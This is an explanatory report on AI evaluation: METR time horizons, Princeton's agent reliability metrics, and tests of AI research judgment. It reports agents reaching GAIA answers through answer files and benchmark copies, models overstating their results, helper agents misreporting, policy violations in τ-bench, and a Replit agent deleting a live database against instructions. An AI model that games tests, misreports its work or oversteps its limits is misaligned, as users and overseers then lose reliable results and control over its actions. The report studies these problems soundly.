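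In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and fitted it to the data. The resulting curve was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means a 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for a model than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

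Nguyen and Fithian tested the spline by repeatedly fitting it to four-fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. It did better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same curve, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

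METR had already written in January that some kind of spline would be better, and that it had kept the simple curve partly so that people could easily understand the method. That was sensible for a chart aimed at the public, but the choice of curve matters more with the longer tasks in TH2. Nguyen and Fithian point out that nothing guarantees the relationship stays straight beyond 30 hours. If week-long tasks turn out to be little harder for a model than day-long ones, horizons could rise sharply without much change in ability.

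They also estimated a general ability score for each model without reference to minutes or hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's numbers may therefore rank the models' capability on this suite reliably, even where the conversion into human time is inaccurate.

### Whether the tasks resemble real work

The broadest criticism is Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer in January 2026. Witkin argued that the tasks are unrealistic, yet people share the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR agrees with much of the premise. On its own page, it describes the tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and warns against concluding that AI can automate jobs. Witkin's argument is therefore stronger against how people use the chart than against the measurement.

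AI agents' time horizons may be much shorter in the workplace than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizon estimates with data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap may partly come from the estimates, because Naam extrapolated them from the models' scores on an index of many other benchmarks instead of using METR's measurements. Still, a gap of this size is consistent with METR's expectation that horizons differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

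A related criticism is that AI laboratories train their models on the kinds of tasks METR uses. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) argued that a company could raise its models' horizon by training them on cybersecurity contests. The post also argued that people in AI safety relied on the chart far too much when forecasting progress and choosing what to research.

METR can answer the narrower charge that models have seen the test itself. It keeps about 85% of its tasks private. When Opus 4.6 did suspiciously well on some of the public ones, METR asked Anthropic, which said it hadn't trained on any of them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. But this doesn't rule out training on *similar* tasks, which is legal, common and hard to detect from outside.

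Training of this kind makes a model better at such tasks, so a longer horizon would still reflect a real capability, though that capability may not extend far beyond them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which laboratories have targeted and where a computer can check the answers. Most tasks in METR's suite can also be checked by a computer. METR's trend is good evidence of rapid progress on long, well-specified software tasks, but much weaker evidence of how wide a range of work the same models can do.

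## The Princeton study of agent reliability

METR's 80% time horizons are much shorter than its 50% ones, which suggests that agents can do a task some of the time long before they can do it reliably. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) measured reliability directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, testing agents built on 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. Accuracy, the average share of tasks an agent gets right, rose far more over that period than reliability did. The newest model in the study is Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or other models from autumn 2026.

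### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet calculate this for AI agents. An agent may reach the right result by breaking a rule, its users might ask for almost anything, and the websites and databases it uses keep changing. The team instead measured four kinds of behaviour that recur in the safety standards of aviation, nuclear power and other industries.

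| Dimension | What the metrics compare or count |
|---|---|
| Consistency | results, types of action, order of actions, and costs when the agent repeats a task |
| Robustness | accuracy when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently |
| Predictability | the agent's stated confidence against its actual results (three metrics) |
| Safety | how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

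The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The team reports safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) stay closer to the engineers' definition in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They say a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. The evidence may expire when someone changes the model, the prompt or a tool. By that standard, the Princeton scores measure behaviour on particular tests and don't certify any product.

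### Two agents that both score 80%

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If $s_1$ to $s_N$ are the shares of runs in which the agent solves each of $N$ tasks, then

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \frac{(2s_1-1)^2 + (2s_2-1)^2 + \dots + (2s_N-1)^2}{N}.$$

A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if exactly half succeed.

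Suppose agent A always solves 80 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 20, while agent B has an 80% chance of solving any task on any run. An ordinary benchmark can't tell them apart, but repeated runs can:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| pass@5 (at least one of five runs succeeds) | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 (all five runs succeed) | 80% | 33% |

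For agent B, outcome consistency is $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$, pass@5 is $1 - 0.2^5$, and pass^5 is $0.8^5$. A company could find out which 20 tasks agent A can't do and give them to people, but it couldn't do this with agent B, because B might fail at any task.

Outcome consistency depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. The average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so an agent with accuracy $a$ must score at least $(2a-1)^2$. Agent B's 0.36 is the lowest possible score at 80% accuracy. At 95% accuracy the minimum is 0.81, and an agent that fails at nearly every task also gets a high score.

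Using only a few runs per task also inflates an inconsistent agent's score, because a few runs can agree by luck. With five runs per task, agent B would score about 0.49 on average. An earlier draft, which the team summarised in AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, understated consistency instead. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the old formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, whether the agent had solved it four times out of five or only twice. Consistency scores from the draft are therefore not comparable with the current ones.

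### How errors compound

The arithmetic behind pass^k also applies to a job with many steps. If each of $n$ independent steps succeeds with probability $p$, they all succeed with probability $p^n$, as in the simple explanation of METR's time horizons. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would finish a 10-step job about 90% of the time and a 100-step job about 37% of the time. To finish the 100-step job 90% of the time, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right.

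Agent B completes a five-step job 33% of the time. If the software notices each failed step and lets the agent try once more, the chance of completing a step rises to 96% and the chance of completing the job to 82%. Agent A gains nothing from a retry, because it fails at the same steps again. So inconsistency can be an advantage, but only if something detects the error and the step can be undone, which is not the case for an email sent to the wrong customer.

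Real steps are rarely independent. An early misunderstanding can make every later step wrong, so those steps can fail more often than the formula predicts. In 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after long exchanges became erratic. The Princeton tests can't show much about this kind of drift because each task was limited to five or ten minutes.

Adding a second agent as a checker may help less than expected for the same reason. If two agents each miss 10% of errors independently, both will miss only 1%. If they tend to miss the same errors, both may miss the full 10%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their individual failure rates understates how often both fail.

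### What the agents had to do

The team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds into a short answer. τ-bench ("tau-bench") simulates an airline's customer service desk. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the airline's policy and changes bookings in a database. The marking program then compares the final database with the correct one. The τ-bench paper introduced pass^k in 2024, and *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) has since combined it with reworded tasks and simulated tool failures in a similar scheme.

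Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. On Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rises from 52.8% on the original 50 tasks to 71.8% on the verified 26, and its predictability score rises from 0.56 to 0.78. Errors in the answer key can lower predictability because an agent that is confident about a correct solution is scored as overconfident.

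The team also had to stop agents from finding the GAIA answers. Some had access to a folder containing a file with the answer, and others went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark.

The protocol calls for five runs of each task. Where possible, the team set to zero the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Results still vary at that setting because tiny differences in computer arithmetic, caused partly by server load, can change a word and everything after it. Products often run at higher temperatures, so their agents may be less consistent than the study suggests.

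The published τ-bench figures fit three runs per task rather than five. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 79.5%, which matches 62 successes in 78 runs, or 26 tasks attempted three times. Five runs per task would make 130 runs, and no whole number of successes out of 130 rounds to 79.5%. The consistency scores also fit three runs. Small differences between models on τ-bench are already less meaningful because there are few tasks, and having fewer runs per task makes them even less so.

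### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

The table gives scores from Princeton for six of the models, averaged over the two benchmarks. GPT-5.2 is in its non-reasoning setting.

| Model | Released | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 62.2% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 46.7% | 0.76 | 0.69 |
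| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Rabanser and colleagues call the gain in reliability over 24 months small, but that depends on how one reads the scale. Claude 3 Haiku failed five out of six tasks and still scored 0.69 for reliability, partly because failing the same tasks every time counts as consistent. That left little room for improvement, and going from 0.69 to 0.85 closes about half of the distance to a perfect score. Accuracy and reliability don't share a unit, so comparing the slopes of their lines on a chart reveals little by itself.

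The finding is more convincing for individual metrics. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 was nearly twice as accurate as GPT-5.2 (62.8% against 33.2%), but its outcome consistency was only slightly higher (0.60 against 0.58). At 0.60, a second run of the same task would give a different result about a quarter of the time. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 succeeded on some runs and failed on others for 5 of the 26 tasks, compared with 6 for GPT-5.2 and 7 for Claude 3 Haiku, which is two years older and could solve only a fifth of the tasks.

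Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. The scoring formula may also contribute, since it counts failing a task on every run as consistent, and smaller models tend to have more such tasks. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash both scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, though their accuracies were 12.9% and 79.2%, respectively.

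Agents were better at repeating the same types of action than at repeating them in the same order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for repeating the mix of actions and 0.53 for repeating their order. Its cost and running time also typically varied by about half their average. A company could accept varied methods if the results were good, but it would find the bills hard to predict.

### Tool failures and changed formats

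The team tested robustness to faults by making tools time out, return errors or send back incomplete data. It tested robustness to environment changes by renaming data fields and reformatting dates and times, for example turning "14:00" into "2:00 PM". Most models lost little or no accuracy in either test. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, while GPT-5.2 kept 62%.

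The fault test was probably gentler than it sounds. The software introduced a fault into 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode it then retried the call up to three times by itself, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls that returned an error to the agent would be

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021.$$

If the experiment followed the pseudocode, an agent making 20 calls would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing any error. High scores on this test therefore don't show that agents cope well with frequent failures. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the environment cover only part of what agents meet in practice.

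### Rewording the request

The same models were more sensitive to how a person phrased the task. Prompt robustness is accuracy on reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\ 1\right).$$

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 68% scores 0.85.

Researchers had known about this weakness for years. In 2021, Tony Zhao and colleagues showed that the format of a prompt, or the order of the worked examples in it, could move GPT-3's accuracy from near chance to near the best results of the time. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting, such as spacing, capital letters and separators, and found accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points for one version of Llama 2. Those tests mostly used models that continued a pattern of examples. Developers have since trained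 models much more heavily to follow instructions, which might have removed the problem.

The Princeton team tested a different kind of change, closer to how real users write. They had GPT-4o write five versions of each task with typos, abbreviations, missing capitals and sentence fragments. For example, a formal question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" On τ-bench, the simulated customer wrote in this informal style throughout the conversation.

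On GAIA, the loss of accuracy was often large. The first two columns of scores come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, and the last column is their product.

| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Prompt robustness | Implied accuracy, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.66 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.82 | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.69 | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.73 | 24% |
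| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.86 | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.91 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.88 | 70% |

Newer models generally did better, but even Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about nine points lower when prompts were phrased casually. The model with the highest overall reliability on GAIA scored only 0.77 for prompt robustness. These losses are much smaller than Sclar's 76 points from 2023, but that figure is the gap between the best and worst formats in an extreme case, while Princeton's is an average loss over many tasks.

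On τ-bench, by contrast, GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a score of 0.872 for that older model, equivalent to a fall from 60% to about 53%. The team's explanation is that an airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading of the request often leads to the same booking. On the open web, a slightly different reading can lead to a different search, different pages and eventually a different answer. If this explanation is right, good results in a tightly structured test are weak evidence that an agent will cope with loosely worded requests elsewhere.

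Some of the rewordings weren't equivalent to the originals. One version of the Eiffel Tower question asks directly for the population of Paris, which solves part of the puzzle for the agent. Others may have dropped an important detail. The filtering described in the paper removed formatting debris and very short texts but didn't check whether the meaning had changed. Part of the measured loss may therefore come from missing information.

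The metric can also hide sensitivity to wording because it compares only averages. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, the agent still scores 1, which indicates no sensitivity, even though twenty results changed.

### Confidence after the fact

When an agent finished a task, the study asked it to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. Calibration measures how closely these ratings match success rates, so that an agent should be right about 80% of the time when it says 80%. Discrimination measures whether successes get higher ratings than failures. The Brier score combines the two. In the version used here, where higher is better,

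$$\text{Brier score} = 1 - \frac{(c_1-y_1)^2 + (c_2-y_2)^2 + \dots + (c_N-y_N)^2}{N},$$

where $c_i$ is the stated confidence on task $i$ as a fraction, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

If agent A says "80%" after every task, it is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone find the mistakes. Its Brier score is

$$1 - (0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2) = 0.84.$$

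If the agent reports 95% confidence after its successes and 10% after its failures, the score rises to 0.996. Its calibration is slightly worse, because it is right every time it reports 95%, but a user could now tell the good answers from the bad.

Calibration has improved a lot. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Claude 3 Haiku's confidence differed from its success rate by 67 points on average. It solved about 21% of the tasks, so its confidence must have been close to 90%. GPT-5.5's average gap was 11 points.

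Discrimination has not improved in the same way. Random ratings would score 0.5, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate model in the study, scored 0.57 on GAIA, while Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.73. Gemini 3.5 Flash's Brier score was 0.80, slightly worse than the 0.835 it would have got by stating its average success rate of 79% after every question. GPT-5.5 did better than it would have by stating its own average, scoring 0.80 against 0.77 on GAIA, but only just did so on τ-bench.

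These ratings also come after the agent has finished a task, so they may help a person decide whether to check the answer, but not which tasks to give the agent. On τ-bench, the agent has already changed the booking or paid the refund by then.

### Fewer broken rules

The clearest improvement was in rule-following. GPT-4o checked the τ-bench transcripts for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong charges or refunds, skipped identity checks, and exceptions that policy didn't allow. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of its runs, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

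Rabanser and colleagues write that most of the remaining violations were of low to moderate severity. But GPT-5.5's violating runs on τ-bench averaged 0.6, slightly above medium, on a scale where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. That average comes from about five runs, and an older model judged how much harm each could do.

The paper also links its metrics to real incidents. In 2025, for example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database after a user had told it not to. The team argues that testing how severe the agent's failures were and how it handled reworded instructions could have revealed the weakness beforehand. This is plausible, but the team made the link after the incident and didn't run the tests on the Replit agent.

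### Whether reliability needs its own measure

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with 100% accuracy is also perfectly consistent, which supports the objection that reliability will improve on its own as models become more capable. But they point out that agents are far from 100% on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep making harder benchmarks. An agent with 80% accuracy could be like agent A, agent B or anything in between, so measuring reliability separately is clearly informative.

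The argument about harder benchmarks is weaker. A business that only needs an agent to change flights doesn't care whether it is inconsistent at research mathematics. If the agent's accuracy on flight changes reached 99.9%, measuring outcome consistency would add almost nothing. Robustness would still matter, because accuracy on clearly worded requests doesn't guarantee accuracy on badly worded ones.

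Others may object that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ten ideas every time would be consistent but not very useful. An agent that tries different methods may also get past obstacles that would stop a more rigid one. The team replies that users can drop or reweight metrics that don't suit their purpose. That is reasonable, but it makes the overall score hard to interpret, since consistency makes up a third of it, and a third of the consistency score depends on whether the agent used similar methods each time.

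It is harder to answer the objection that the study used only two benchmarks, one with just 26 tasks, and one harness for each. Harnesses can change scores greatly, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed. The team also ran OpenAI's models through an older interface than the one OpenAI recommends, which may have hurt GPT-5.5's performance on GAIA, where agents have to keep track of long searches.

A follow-up, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), gives some support to the finding about confidence. It applied the same framework to CORE-Bench, which tests agents on reproducing published research, and used several harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. No agent appeared to do better than random guessing at telling its correct results from its incorrect ones. Poor discrimination is therefore unlikely to result only from the Princeton team's harnesses, though the other findings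 still need wider tests.

### Reviewed assistants and unattended systems

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be useful or unacceptable, depending on whether someone can catch its mistakes before they take effect. A programmer who asks a coding assistant for ten changes can read them, run the tests and reject the one that is wrong. The assistant saves time as long as checking the code is quicker than writing it. Rabanser and colleagues think this is why coding assistants spread widely despite their uneven reliability.

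If an airline let the same kind of agent handle 1,000 refund requests a day without review, the agent would make about 100 mistakes a day, overpaying some customers and wrongly refusing others. The airline would also be responsible for those mistakes. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages after its chatbot falsely told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, even though the company argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

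Between these two cases, a company can let the agent act alone on some tasks and send the rest to people. This works well if the agent always fails in the same places, as agent A does, or has low confidence when it is wrong. It works badly with most of the agents in the study, because their confidence is a poor guide to which results need checking. Fluent answers and a long run of correct ones can also make human reviewers less careful, so a rare error may be more likely to get past them than a common one.

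*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that banks and other financial firms set minimum results before testing begins, keep the metrics separate rather than combining them into one score, and run more tests where mistakes would be more costly. The number of tests can get very large. After 300 independent runs without an error, a tester can be only about 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 error-free runs, and a change to the model or the prompt could mean starting again.

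## Research and other work with no automatic marking

A program can mark most of the tasks in the tests described so far, for example by running code against its tests or comparing a booking with the database. Mathematics allows an even stricter check, and in 2026 AI proved several major open conjectures. Most professional work has no such check. People have to judge whether a research question was worth asking or whether a client will be happy with a design, because no program can establish either. AI's record on this kind of work is weaker, and there is much less evidence about it.

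### What a computer-checked proof shows

On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of class groups. A class group measures how far a number system departs from the rule that every number factorises into primes in only one way. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), a team of AI agents using an internal version of Gemini 4 produced the proof with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems.

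A machine-checked proof of a previously unproved conjecture is about as good as evidence of a capability gets. Proof-checking software accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps, so fluent writing can't hide a gap. Contamination is hardly a concern either, because there was no known proof for the model to memorise. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but that is much less work than checking the proof.

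The proof is weaker evidence of autonomy. Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra posed the problem, and number theorists had agreed for decades that it mattered, so the agents didn't have to find a question worth answering. Pagano's guidance could have been anything from choosing a case to supplying a key idea.

A single proof is also no evidence that the agents are reliable, since it would be just as valid if they had failed at fifty other conjectures. Unreliability hardly matters in mathematics, because a failed attempt uses only computing time and the checker rejects it. This makes pass@k (the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds) a sensible measure. Without a checker, a person has to sort the good attempts from the bad, and each extra attempt adds to that work.

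Automatic checks also help developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and an algorithm adjusts it to make the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. This requires an easy way to tell success from failure. According to Newsroom America, this training is harder where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A benchmark of easily marked tasks will therefore probably overstate how good models are at other tasks.

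### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a test in which models tried to invent a method for training AI. Human researchers had recently devised a good one that the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

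A lack of automatic marking can't explain this failure, because Epoch AI could express the gain as a number. Work that is easy to mark can still be open-ended, because measuring how well a method works is little help in thinking of a better one.

Fable 5's 2% is weak evidence about what models can do in general, because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). Two newer models did better in Epoch AI's test but still didn't fully solve it. They already knew of the human method, so the test partly measured their recall.

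### Two papers graded by the original authors

Kirgis and colleagues went further and set no numerical target. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Those researchers then graded what the agent wrote as if reviewing it for a conference. Kirgis's team calls this a shadow evaluation.

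One question was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model built for tables of data receives data unlike what it was given before. Neither question included hints about promising approaches. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each had six days, \$3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for computing hardware and full access to the web.

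| Authors' grades | Personas paper | Data-shift paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing hardware environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the runs, 9 of the 11 coauthors who answered a question about likely problems had expected the agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for a more readable draft. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a similar setup had built and released an iPhone app by itself.

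The agents' judgment was much worse. They started with hypotheses similar to the original authors' first ideas, but tested them on small datasets, mostly synthetic or hand-picked, and gave up on the hypotheses quickly. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

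A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished document, rejected every draft of the agents' papers over fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a new approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at recognising poor research than at producing good research. They also note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

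Both agents also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after the AI reviewer rejected it again. When the team repeated the data-shift experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness, that agent spent the whole \$3,000 in just over two days. It did find a real dataset, but it repeated most of the other failures, so neither Opus 4.8 nor OpenClaw can fully explain them.

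The agents were at least fairly honest. The team found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their findings more compelling, and they dropped attractive claims that the evidence contradicted. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the lead agent caught the error each time.

### How far to trust the rejections

The study had only two questions and five runs, two of which were pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report failure instead. The team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is imminent.

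Nobody asked a human researcher to answer the same questions in six days for comparison either, and NeurIPS rejects most submissions. But the grades were near the bottom of the scale, and the graders objected more to the reasoning and the choice of data than to the amount of work. The rejections are good evidence about how these models perform on these questions, but weaker evidence about AI development as a whole because, as Kirgis and colleagues say, nobody knows how much of that development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving well-defined measures.

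Blind peer review would remove the graders' bias, and AI-written papers have passed it. In 2025, one of three manuscripts from an automated system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. But peer review is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

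Paper acceptance is also easy to game, because AI-written papers are cheap to produce. If each paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has about an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted, and can announce it without mentioning the others. Readers would see a pass@10 result (at least one success in ten attempts) and might mistake it for the system's usual standard.

### Designing experiments in TasteVal

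AI looks far better at research on the benchmark in Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026). They tested 20 models on eight open-ended AI research problems and recruited 24 experts for comparison. The model designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100 (a powerful Nvidia chip) or 120 hours of elapsed time. The human baseline for each problem is the best attempt by any of its experts.

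Jaffe and Sherburn measure how much experimental computing a model needs to match the best expert's score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so where the best expert needed 40 hours on the chip, it would typically need about 17. The 95% interval for that ratio is 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be slight or very large. The model's runs also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' did. Each problem had only about three experts, so the best attempt is a harder standard than a typical expert's but probably not the best the field could do.

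On TasteVal, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but their final scores still double only about every 14.6 months. Diminishing returns could explain the difference. If the second half of a run usually adds only a little to the score, a model that finishes slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's result long before the end. A laboratory that is short of chips will care about efficiency, while one that wants the best possible method will care more about the final score.

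TasteVal's fixed coding agent stops a model from scoring well just because it is a good programmer. But it also leaves out part of the work, since researchers sometimes discover while writing their own code that an experiment isn't testing what they thought. Using set problems leaves out even more, because Jaffe and Sherburn count picking interesting problems as part of research taste, and TasteVal measures only what comes after that choice.

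Each problem also has a score, which the model can use to check whether an idea is working. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no score, so they had to judge when the evidence was good enough, and they judged this badly. Some of the contrast may be due to the newer model, since Opus 5.5 came out after the shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with stronger models than Opus 4.8, but they don't name Opus 5.5 among them.

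### Evaluations, arguments and proposals

METR has similarly found models to be better at engineering than at judgment. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take people weeks. These agents were much weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating an adversary.

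The November update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR included two tasks that test judgment, one of which asked models to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar is a competent design rather than one METR would use. On that reading, the models have improved a lot in a year but still don't produce evaluations that save METR's researchers any work.

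In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR has a dataset for this kind of test, LMCA, which contains conceptual arguments rated by people. METR (2026) also used it in September to evaluate Opus 5.5. If models are marked on how well they agree with human ratings, a model loses points for noticing a flaw the raters missed. That probably doesn't happen often enough to explain the whole gap, but it could matter more as models improve.

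Anthropic's benchmark TASTE (unrelated to TasteVal) shows how hard it is to get a stable human standard. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, the model has to pick the one that experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort, compared with 50% for guessing.

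The researchers' initial scores predicted other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The figure rose to 68% after they discussed and revised their scores and Anthropic dropped the less confident ones. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the models in *TASTE* had no chance to discuss and revise. The reply was that it is more principled to give a model more time to think by raising its reasoning effort. This only partly answers the objection, because a model that thinks for longer still doesn't hear from anyone who disagrees.

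### Speeding up research without replacing researchers

A model with poor judgment can still speed up research if people supply the judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the size of this effect at one company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main result is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. More than half of the acceleration is probably due to AI. Outsiders can't properly check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

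Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 had said that the model was "far from substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers, and that internal measures didn't show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. The two documents don't necessarily conflict. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for, say, 60% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.6 times as fast.

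A doubling also does not mean that the models can work alone. METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement on automatically checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research and development. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite.

### Paid work marked by people

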